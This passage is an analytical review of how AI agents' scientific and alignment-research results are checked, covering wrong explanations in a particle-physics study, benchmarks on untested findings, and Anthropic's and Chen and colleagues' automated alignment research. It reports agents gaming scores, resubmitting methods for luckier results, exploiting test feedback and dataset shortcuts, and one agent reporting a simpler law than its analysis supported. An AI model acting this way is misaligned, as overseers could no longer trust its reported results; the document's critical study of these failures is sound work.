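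The agents' measure depends heavily on how many photons arrive. At 10 metres a typical electron event has 114 photons and a typical muon event has 14. Suppose each photon independently has a 2% chance of arriving very late. Then 90% of events with 114 photons contain at least one very late photon, compared with 25% of events with 14.

A single late photon can change the score greatly. If the ordinary photons all arrive within 20 nanoseconds and a late one arrives at 100, the first quarter of the range lasts 25 nanoseconds and includes all the ordinary photons. Without the late photon, it lasts only 5 nanoseconds and includes far fewer. Electron events therefore score higher because they are brighter. At 25 metres, both particles produce about four photons per event, and the advantage disappears. In a larger sample pooled from other episodes, the order reversed at 25 metres, to 0.48 for electrons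 and 0.53 for muons.

A checker could test this explanation without another simulation by randomly discarding photons from the electron events at 10 metres until each has about 14. If the number of photons is responsible for the gap, this should remove most of it.

### Too little data or no effect

The fixed window also became unreliable at 25 metres. Muons scored higher than electrons in every run at 10, 17 and 20 metres, but failed to do so in 11 of 26 runs at 25 metres. According to Eulig, the window measures a real difference, but 50 events with about four photons each are too few to show it. More events would help, but the agents' explanation would still be wrong because electrons do not produce the sharper burst it assumes.

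The fixed window separates muons from electrons less well at 25 metres than at 10, and a shortage of data is only part of the problem. Pooling about 500 events of each kind at 25 metres gave 0.428 for muons and 0.418 for electrons, a difference within one standard error. If the run were merely too small, its confidence interval would still include the 0.20 gap seen at 10 metres, but this much data rules out a gap anywhere near that size. The gap shrank partly because the first photon always falls inside its own window, so an event with four photons scores at least 0.25 whichever particle produced it.

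If the true gap at 25 metres is 0.01, at least 3,900 events of each kind would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting it. Eulig's view that a real difference remains there is plausible, but it is based on the physics and the results at shorter distances.

### The regime-shift check

Eulig proposes a one-step check, in which a regime is a setting such as a particular distance:

1. Write down the agent's explanation.
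2. Use it to predict which group will score higher at a neighbouring setting that the agent did not use to support its claim.
3. Find existing data for that setting, or run the simulation there once.
4. If the prediction fails, ask a person to review the claim before anyone relies on it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that electron showers spread out the arrival times more than muons do at every distance. This was true at 10 metres, with a standard deviation of 5.68 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.73 for muons. At 20 metres, muons had the larger spread, with 10.25 nanoseconds compared with 9.10 for electrons. The agent already had these numbers in its results.

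The check exposed four of the seven faulty explanations. It missed the three from the open-ended prompt because those agents had seen the gap fade with distance and claimed only that the measure worked where it did. Their explanations of why it worked were still wrong. Eulig tested these with a companion check, which takes a measure already known to be sound and recomputes it on the agent's own data.

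| Episodes | Agent's claim | What the agent's own data showed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, open-ended (three) | Electrons produce a sharper first burst | Muons had more light in the first nanosecond | Companion recomputation |
| Claude, misleading background | Muon arrival times spread over 10 to 15 ns because of the track's geometry | 6.73 ns at 10 m, against 6.52 for electrons | Regime shift |
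| Gemini 2.5 Flash, five steps | Electron times spread more at every distance | Muon times spread more at 20 and 25 m | Regime shift |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, five steps | Muon times spread more because of the angle of the light | Electron times spread more at 10 m | Regime shift |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, misleading background | Muon times reliably spread more | Electron times spread more at 25 m | Regime shift |

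The regime-shift check needs only the agent's claim and a trustworthy source of data at the new setting. A checker can therefore use it on a new discovery. The companion recomputation requires knowing a sound measure beforehand, so it suits replications and benchmarks better than open research problems.

The Claude agent with the misleading background rejected the false claim about early light, as did the other four Claude agents with that prompt. It then came up with a faulty explanation of its own, attributing the muon's spread in arrival times to the length of its track. The spread comes mostly from a few late photons. Removing the latest 5% of photons from each event reduced the spread at 10 metres from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds in the pooled data.

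A single run at the new setting can also mislead the checker. In the last row of the table, the muon times at 25 metres spread less in the agent's run of 50 events, but they spread more in the pooled data, as the agent had predicted. The one-nanosecond measure is sound, yet it would have failed the same test in 11 of 26 runs. Step 3 therefore needs enough data for a confidence interval, especially where the signal is weak.

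Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching seven out of seven does not show how often they would work on new episodes. One person classified all the episodes, which came from one simulation at one particle energy. Claude made only five attempts per prompt, and each Gemini model made one. The Gemini models also ran in different software. The study therefore shows that this kind of error occurs, but not how common it is.

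### Right predictions from wrong explanations

An explanation can pass a regime-shift check and still be wrong. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) gave a Claude Code agent data from simulated worlds with slightly altered physical laws. The agent had to state the law, and the study then used that law to predict later motion and motion from new starting conditions. In the world with altered air resistance, all five attempts predicted well enough to pass, but only one recovered the law. In one of the other four, the agent's analysis had favoured a law close to the true one, but the agent reported the textbook law because it was simpler, and that law still passed both tests.

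The opposite happened with altered gravity. Four of five attempts recovered the law, but only one passed the prediction tests. Chauhan suggests that small numerical errors built up over many orbits. A failed prediction can therefore come from an inaccurate constant in an otherwise correct law. These results are early, with 22 of 60 planned trials graded, almost all of them from the altered worlds.

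Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, also scored predictions and explanations separately, for eleven models in 22 simulated worlds. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 26 open problems from six sciences. They scored how well each agent's explanation predicted new measurements and how many expert-written questions about the underlying science it could answer.

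| | Prediction | Scientific insight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| Published human work | 48.8% | 69.7% |

The insight score favours the human work because the experts drew some of the questions from it. However, the agents also missed obvious tests. While studying a fusion reactor, Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that one of its results might be a numerical artifact of a simulation setting, but it did not change the setting to check.

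Sometimes an agent's correct answer does not depend on the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested agents on 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. They edited the data so that the evidence for the correct answer was missing or pointed to a different answer. The Claude agents were 95% accurate on the original data and 83% accurate with no data. Just 41% of the time, they answered correctly, reacted when the evidence disappeared and followed it when it reversed. In one run, the researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed it was missing but still gave it as the answer.

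On ten of the tasks, replacing the gene names with codes raised the share of runs in which the agents followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. This suggests that the agents could analyse the data but often relied on what they already knew. A scientist might also distrust data that contradict established biology, but in most of the runs where the agents kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

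### When the outcome is enough

Checking an explanation takes time and is not always necessary. Eulig accepts that testing an agent's output on held-out data is enough when the conditions of use match those of the test. Someone who only needs to sort particles of this energy at 10 metres could use the agents' measure, although counting photons would be simpler. But Eulig objects that scientific claims usually extend to untested conditions, for which no held-out data exist. The claim that the measure works because electron showers are compact, for example, has consequences at other distances, and those need their own test.

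Better-equipped agents might also make fewer of these mistakes. Eulig's agents worked alone. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes agents that consult the scientific literature and review each other's work, and argues that this is enough to plan, carry out and write up a credible particle-physics analysis. Access to the literature could help as the prompt that supplied the answer did, but only where someone has already published a sound method. Eulig warns that reviewers who see only an agent's reasoning may approve a coherent but wrong explanation, and recommends also giving them the result of a regime-shift check.

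### How seldom agents test their findings on other data

Agents could run many of these checks themselves, but they rarely do. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific domains. In 53% of the records analysed, the agent stated a hypothesis without testing it, and in 68% it gathered evidence but ignored it. These figures are approximate because an AI model labelled the records. The agents also used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

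*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) measured more directly whether agents test their findings on separate data. Its 40 tasks were built from published studies in ten scientific fields. Each agent received a dataset and a neutral research goal, without the study's conclusions, and had to decide what the data supported. An AI judge then scored every claim on 29 items, using the analyses the agent had run. On most items, an agent earned no credit for only proposing a test.

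The researchers tested four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, all running the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives the range of their scores as percentages of the available points.

| What the judge scored | Points earned |
|---|---|
| Novelty of the claim | 83–87% |
| A traceable path from data to claim | 78–81% |
| Stating what would overturn the claim | 29–33% |
| Controls, such as data containing no signal | 11–16% |
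| Robustness to other samples, seeds or methods | 9–14% |
| Testing the claim on separate data | 0–0.4% |

Across all 724 claims, the agents earned about 14 of the 7,240 points available for testing on separate data. Yang and colleagues give three reasons. Some datasets had no natural second part to set aside. Half of the points required proof that the agent had fixed its criteria beforehand or kept discovery separate from validation, which is hard to show in one continuous session. Agents also rarely set data aside when they could have.

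Yang and colleagues think the last reason matters most, but they have not yet measured how much each reason contributed. The difficulty of proving when the agent set its criteria cannot fully explain the near-zero score, because the agents also earned almost none of the other half of the points. The number of tasks without a suitable second dataset is unknown, so the score does not directly show how often agents skipped a test they could have run.

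The choice of model may also matter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 29.9% on prediction in *EurekaBench*, well below the best models, and here it ran with its extended reasoning switched off. Each program attempted each task only once, and no human experts checked the judge's scores.

Yang and colleagues plan a two-phase version in which the agent receives the validation data only after recording its claim and the criteria for testing it. Anyone who commissions research from an agent can do the same by withholding part of the data until the agent submits its report.

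## An alignment method that worked on small models and not in production

In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, its AI agents found several new ways to train language models. The researchers tested two of the methods on new subjects, using data the agents had not used, and got mixed results. They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, and could not measure a clear improvement.

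### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Developers train AI models partly on human judgements of their answers. This becomes difficult when people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, for example when the answer is a million-line program. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) proposed a way to study this with existing models. A small model stands in for the human judge, and a larger one for the AI system that the human cannot check.

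1. Train the small model, the weak teacher, on true labels and measure its accuracy.
2. Use the teacher to label new examples, mistakes included, and train the large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train a second copy of the large model on true labels, to find out how well the student could have done with a perfect teacher.

The result is a score called the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

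Suppose the task is to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher is right 60% of the time, and a student trained on true labels is right 80% of the time. If a student trained on the teacher's labels reaches 65%, its score is the fraction of the gap it recovered, (65 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.25. A score of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm, and a negative score means the student did worse than its teacher. The score is unreliable when the gap is small. If the student trained on true labels reached only 64%, a one-point error in measuring the other student's accuracy would change the score by 0.25.

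A student that copied its teacher exactly would score 0. A student can do better because a large model has often learned most of what it needs before this training starts, and even flawed labels can indicate which task to perform. Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. On the data that OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

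The attempted improvements did not carry over well from task to task. Training a series of gradually larger models, each on labels from the one before, helped with chess puzzles, but only a little with language tasks and not at all with the ChatGPT data. Poor transfer was therefore a problem in this field before agents began to design the methods.

### A score of 0.97

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how Anthropic gave the problem to agents. The task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies, using public data. The models came from Qwen, a family of openly available language models. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, small enough that a training run took less than two hours.

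Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days. Each started from its own vaguely worded direction, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents shared their findings and code, and could send predictions to a scoring server without limit. Their best method scored 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

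That is a gain of 0.74 over the best tuned baseline, but the agents spent more hours on the problem. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists the result as an improvement over a "bounded human comparison".

The 0.97 is also the best of many scores, so selection inflates it to some extent. The agents never received the test labels, but they used test scores to decide what to try next. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect became a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many seeds, kept the one that scored best, used it to train the next model and repeated the process. A model that happens to suit the test questions may pass some of that advantage on to the next model, so the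 inflation can grow with each round.

Some runs also raised their scores without solving the task. Anthropic's news post about the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the team disqualified those entries. Limiting how often the agents could request a score helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten requests over hundreds of hours.

Even if the score of 0.97 were not inflated, it would be weak evidence of how well agents do less clearly defined research. Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single numerical score that agents can work to increase. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each, and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of the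 agents' papers. Among other faults, the agents had abandoned promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets.

### The same models on maths and code

Wen, Qiu and colleagues next applied two of the agents' ideas to new subjects. The student now had to judge whether a maths solution or a piece of code was correct. The researchers allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to add or remove any part of a method. The table also includes the later production test, which used a different idea.

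| Task and student | What changed | Idea | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat replies, Qwen | Nothing | Best idea | 0.97 |
| Maths, Qwen | Subject | Best idea | 0.94 |
| Maths, Qwen | Subject | Second idea | 0.75 |
| Code, Qwen | Subject | Best idea | 0.47 |
| Code, Qwen | Subject | Second idea | Made matters worse |
| Chat replies, Qwen | Nothing | EM posterior | 0.78 |
| Chat replies, Claude Sonnet 4 | Model, data and infrastructure | EM posterior | 0.5 points better, within noise |

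The best idea did almost as well on maths as on chat replies, which it probably would not have done if it had been picked mainly for a lucky score on the chat test. On code it scored 0.47, still about double the best result from the methods that people had tuned. That is a gain of roughly 0.24, about a third of the original 0.74. The result would fail under a rule that required half of the original gain, but it would satisfy someone who only wanted a better method for checking code.

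The second idea failed on code because it relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions (its answers before any training on the task), which were much weaker on code than on maths. These predictions can help correct the teacher's mistakes when they are better than the teacher's labels, but giving them more weight mostly adds errors when they are close to random.

This explanation is easier to accept because the models stayed the same and the researchers knew how good the student's first guesses were on each subject. If it is right, such a method should also fail anywhere else the student's untrained judgement is poor.

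### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

The method that the researchers tried in production also depends on the strong model's untrained judgement. They call it EM posterior, after expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for estimating hidden quantities in alternating steps. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it favours one of them.
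2. Estimate how reliable the weak teacher is on each kind of example. The clues include the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees.
3. Combine the teacher's label with the strong model's preference using Bayes' rule, which weighs each source by its reliability.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

For example, suppose the teacher prefers reply B and is right 60% of the time on examples like this one. If the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, the combined probability for A is

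(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%

and the method overturns the teacher's label. If the strong model gives A only a 52% chance, the combined probability is 42%, and the teacher's label stands. When nearly all of the strong model's preferences are that faint, the student trains on much the same labels as before, and the method has nothing to contribute.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpful replies. Their best configuration improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to them, the untrained model's preferences on these data were too weak to correct many labels.

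The researchers suspect that they asked for the preferences in the wrong way. They had the model answer with a single letter, A or B, and did not try letting it reason first or scoring it another way. They don't think the failure shows that the method cannot work on large models.

The two official accounts disagree about which method failed. The technical post names EM posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the small models. The Anthropic news post calls it the agents' "most effective method", which would be the one that scored 0.97, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeated this. The technical post is probably right, because it is more specific and describes how the method works. If so, the production test did not cover the method that scored 0.97.

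The size of the failure is also unclear. The 0.5 points cannot be compared directly with 0.78, which is a share of the gap. Measured from the teacher's score, half a point would be a recovery of 0.025 if true labels added 20 points and 0.25 if they added 2. Neither post gives a confidence interval, so a small real gain is possible, but the 0.5 came from the best of several configurations, which tends to make it too high.

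### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Moving from Qwen to production changed the model, the data and the training infrastructure at once, and any of these changes could have removed the gain. Running the method on the Qwen models with the production data would have tested the effect of the data alone. Running it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the public data would have shown whether the method could still work with the larger model and Anthropic's infrastructure.

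Model size alone could have made the result better or worse. Burns and colleagues found that larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it on chess puzzles. Wen, Qiu and colleagues add that searching on small models can cause agents to miss good ideas. Methods that used reinforcement learning or put worked examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models, which may have been too weak to benefit from them.

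Earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4 supports the researchers' suspicion about the way they asked. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained a chat assistant from this model without human labels. Their method also uses the model's own judgement, but it considers the answers together rather than in isolation. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, and it rules out contradictions such as preferring both A to B and B to A.

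The team labelled 5,000 pairs of replies in this way. The resulting assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with production-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The model therefore contained useful preferences that a suitable method could extract. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also found that asking untrained models directly, without examples, was often no better than guessing on three standard tests. This makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the two projects used different data and measures.

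The data could also have been at fault. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard test sets make methods of this general kind look better than they are. These sets usually contain equal numbers of true and false examples, include only questions with clear answers, and rarely contain a feature that stands out to the model more than the truth does.

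The researchers built datasets without these advantages, and no method they tested worked reliably on any of the three problems. When the task was to judge the accuracy of political statements, for instance, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Preference data from a real product could easily contain pairs with no clear winner, or pairs in which tone or length stands out more than helpfulness. The production test did not cover either possibility.

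Before running the whole method, a checker could have done a quick test by asking the strong model to judge a few hundred pairs that already had human labels. With 400 pairs, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 52% would have been indistinguishable from guessing. The checker could then have tried other ways of asking before training anything. The same test on code would have indicated that the second idea was likely to fail.

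### Shortcuts that pass an out-of-distribution test

The researchers kept maths and code for the transfer tests because agents that worked on these subjects directly found too many shortcuts. A shortcut is a pattern that happens to predict the right label in a dataset but is not part of the task. The usual way to expose one is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data. For maths, the test problems came from a different collection, and for code they were harder than the training problems.

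These tests did not expose the shortcuts. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that methods which exploited patterns in the maths and code datasets also scored highly on the out-of-distribution data, because the same patterns held there. Testing on new or harder problems does not expose a shortcut if the pattern comes from something the original and new datasets share, such as the way their makers collected or labelled the examples.

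The same thing could happen with the spam filter. Suppose a company collects spam by asking its staff to forward it, so nearly every spam message in the dataset has "Fwd:" in its subject line. A filter could score well by looking only for "Fwd:". It would do equally well on next month's mail, even if the spam were very different, because the staff would still be forwarding it. To expose the shortcut, a checker would have to delete "Fwd:" from the subject lines or use mail collected in another way.

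In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in models that answer questions by picking out words from a passage. One known shortcut is to choose words that appear near the question's words in the passage. To measure how much a model relied on a shortcut, they split the test questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, and compared the model's accuracy on the two groups.

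They then ranked the models by their reliance on shortcuts and compared this ranking with rankings by ordinary test scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the ranking from NewsQA, an out-of-distribution dataset, scored 0.75. Those from two others, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, scored only 0.25 and 0.09. The ranking from test questions in the same dataset the models had trained on scored 0.70, so a poorly chosen out-of-distribution test was much less informative than a test on the original dataset.

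One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on SearchQA, its accuracy fell by about 16% on questions where the shortcuts did not apply, compared with 3% for a model trained on the original dataset. A model that relies on such shortcuts could therefore score higher on SearchQA. But shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because a model trained on TriviaQA had almost as large a fall in accuracy, yet TriviaQA was one of the best datasets for ranking the others. The study covered only one kind of task and a handful of known shortcuts.

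Dividing the test questions works only if the checker already knows which shortcut to look for. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did not foresee the shortcuts their agents found, and patching the test environment led the agents to find others. Testing a method on a different subject is a stronger check because it doesn't require guessing the shortcut. The agents had developed the best idea on chat replies, so they could not have designed it around a pattern in the maths data. Its score of 0.94 on maths is therefore better evidence than the same score from a method developed on maths, although a student can still pick up an unintended pattern during training.

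For future experiments, the researchers recommend having agents work on several subjects and datasets at once, and then testing the resulting methods on entirely new data. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) took this approach.

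## Alignment methods that held on new tests and larger models

An alignment failure is bad behavior by an AI model despite its training, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy) or stating something false despite having the correct information (deception). In August 2026 Chen and colleagues reported that agents had found training methods against ten such failures. The methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on larger models.

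Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They usually tried 150 to 220 methods on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents knew which three to five benchmarks would be used to score their models but never saw the test questions. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and an AI monitor read every method's code to enforce this.

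The best method against deception trained the small model to keep the answer it gives when asked plainly, even when the prompt encourages a different one. For example, the model says Canberra when asked plainly for the capital of Australia, but it may say Sydney if the user offers a tip for a pleasing answer or plants a false claim in the prompt. The training also included matching prompts with a true claim in place of the false one, so that the model would not learn to contradict every claim a user makes.

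### How the score works

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The model before the agents' training is the baseline, so the closed fraction is the gain divided by the largest possible gain. Suppose a method has these results on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Closed fraction |
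|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 0.75 |
| B | 20% | 80% | 0.75 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The ordinary average of the closed fractions is 0.5. The agents' score was the geometric mean, which multiplies the three fractions together and takes the cube root:

∛(0.75 × 0.75 × 0) = 0

If a method makes no improvement on one benchmark, or makes it worse, the whole score is therefore zero. If C rose to 55%, its closed fraction would be 0.1 and the score would be 0.38. This gives an agent a strong reason to work on its weakest benchmark. The best method against sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another but scored only 26% overall, so it must have closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third.

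### Results under the changed conditions

The table shows the best score for each failure, the held-out test and the larger model on which the researchers re-ran the method.

| Failure | Gap closed in the search | Held-out test | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games | Qwen, 2× |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive | Gemma, 4.5× |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | A model that uses tools | Qwen, 2× |
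| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | 67% | New attacks and a new grader | Phi to Olmo, 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | New occupations and format | Olmo to Phi, 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different privacy law | Phi, 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games | Llama to Phi, 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries | Llama, 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | Olmo to Phi, 2× |
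| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pushback from the user | Qwen, 2× |

On the held-out tests, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect, each would win about half the time, and ten wins out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is harder to judge because Chen and colleagues show the held-out scores in a bar chart without giving the numbers.

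Some held-out tests differed less from the original benchmarks than others. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out questions came from a benchmark the agents were already optimising for, although they covered different games or a different law. Every held-out test also targeted the same cause of failure as the original benchmarks, so a method that stopped a model from lying under pressure, for instance, could pass without stopping it from lying on request.

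The gains also held when the researchers ran the methods on larger models. For four failures, the larger model also came from a different family, such as Phi instead of Llama.

The third test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario, talks to the model under test and tries to provoke the bad behaviour. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, and ran conversations of one, three and five turns. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. Chen and colleagues don't list the exceptions, but they write in an appendix that the trained models were never worse, so the exceptions were presumably ties.

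For two failures, they also used three-turn conversations to audit weaker methods from the agents' ranking. The ranking included only methods that had improved every benchmark and passed the general-ability checks.

| Petri score (lower is safer) | Untrained | Bottom of ranking | 10th percentile | Middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

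If a perfect Petri score is 1, the winning method against prompt injection closed 86% of the gap to that score, about the same as the 79% on its benchmarks. The winning method against deception closed only 28%, compared with 82% on its benchmarks. The two scales measure different things, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the methods described as having "held up" include one whose gain stayed about the same size and one whose gain shrank a lot.

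In both cases, a method from the middle of the ranking did about as well as the winner. The later part of the search may have improved only the benchmark scores, or these small models may have had little room to become safer. Chen and colleagues did not run the experiments that would distinguish these explanations. One method at the bottom of the ranking made the model more deceptive than it was with no training, even though it improved every deception benchmark.

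Two further searches accepted only methods that an AI judge considered unusual. The unusual method for reducing power seeking scored the same on the benchmarks as the ordinary one (41%) but was far safer under Petri. The unusual method for reducing sycophancy scored higher on the benchmarks than the ordinary one (34% against 23%) but did worse under Petri. Benchmark scores were therefore enough to show that a method helped, but they were a poor way to choose between two good methods.

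### Which test was independent

The researchers first used the held-out benchmark to test the top-ranked method for each failure. They then took the top three methods and chose the one with the best held-out score for the Petri audits and the larger models. Because the benchmark served as validation data for that choice, the chosen method's score on it is slightly too high.

Picking the highest-scoring of the three methods probably inflated its score only slightly. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the three methods were equally good, the top scorer would appear up to about 3 points better than it really was. The larger models answered the same held-out questions, so a method that happened to suit those questions could have kept some of that advantage. Petri is a cleaner test because nobody had used it to choose among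 the methods.

The selection effect is larger for the scores from the search itself, since each is the best of roughly 150, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic reports that repeated runs against deception closed 85% of the gap on average, so the 82% did not come from one lucky search. But that average also uses the best score from each run.

Some agents exploited this bias deliberately. A monitor that read the records of 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39, and in 26 of those the agent had submitted the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described resubmitting as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these repeats reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but none became a reported result.

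### Optimising a single benchmark

To find out whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team of agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark, then tested the winning method on three others.

| Benchmark | Used in the search | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
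| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

The paper's text discusses only the two Tensor Trust results and concludes that the method had learned something specific to one benchmark. The InjecAgent result, which appears in a chart, does not fit that conclusion. It also reveals a weakness in the main experiment, which used InjecAgent as the held-out benchmark for prompt injection. A checker who used only that benchmark would have passed the method, even though the method had made the model worse at resisting one of the other attacks.

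The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents and a different benchmark for each team. In the three teams, the typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the team's own benchmark. On the three other measures, each team's average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. One measure rose and two fell.

That average is a little misleading because one of the three measures, as Chen and colleagues explain in a caption, was the share of harmless requests that the model answered. If a model became safer but less helpful, the two changes would partly cancel out in the average. But two measures fell for each team, and only one could have been helpfulness, so at least one safety score fell every time.

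These experiments involved only a few teams and don't show how many benchmarks are enough, but they support building variety into the task before the agent starts, as well as into the re-run afterwards. In April, Anthropic had already identified the main bottleneck in such research as choosing measures that agents can optimise without overfitting. For the spam filter, the agent could work with mail from three companies and be scored by the geometric mean of the three closed fractions. The checker should hold back mail from at least two more companies, since a single held-out collection might behave as InjecAgent did.

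### Side effects

A model can look safer by becoming less useful, so the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, school mathematics or the ability to follow instructions. A method failed only if its 95% interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the allowed margin, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, so the loss is probably real. School mathematics scores also fell by 10 points for the method against reward hacking. The first version of the paper says the methods preserved general ability. A later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026),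 says "largely preserving" and drops "reliably" from the title.

A model can look safe even more easily by refusing everything. In the jailbreak experiment, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark, compared with 29% for methods that passed. The model that refused the most answered only 6% of harmless requests.

### Searches on larger models

Chen and colleagues also had agents search for methods directly on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. The list partly differed from the original ten and included behaviour related to self-harm and child safety.

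The researchers took the geometric mean over the behaviours that improved and multiplied it by the share of behaviours that improved. A method that closes half the gap on one of the ten behaviours and changes nothing else scores 0.5 × 1/10 = 5%. A plain geometric mean would often have been zero, because the models already behaved well in some respects and had little room to improve in them.

| Model | Score of the best accepted method | Average Petri score, before and after | Highest rejected score |
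|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 21.6% | 6.20 to 4.92 | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 6.54 to 4.30 | 54.4% |

Both of the highest-scoring methods failed the check on refusals, and the one for the 72-billion-parameter model also made the model worse at mathematics. The best accepted methods only just passed the refusal check. They were picked from hundreds of attempts, so their refusals could easily have measured low by chance, and it would be worth measuring them again.

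These searches show that agents can find methods for a large model when they work on it directly. Unlike the re-runs on larger models, they do not test whether methods found on a small model carry over. The agents were also optimising a score from Petri, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

The same limits apply to a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, could create training data for the early version but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%.

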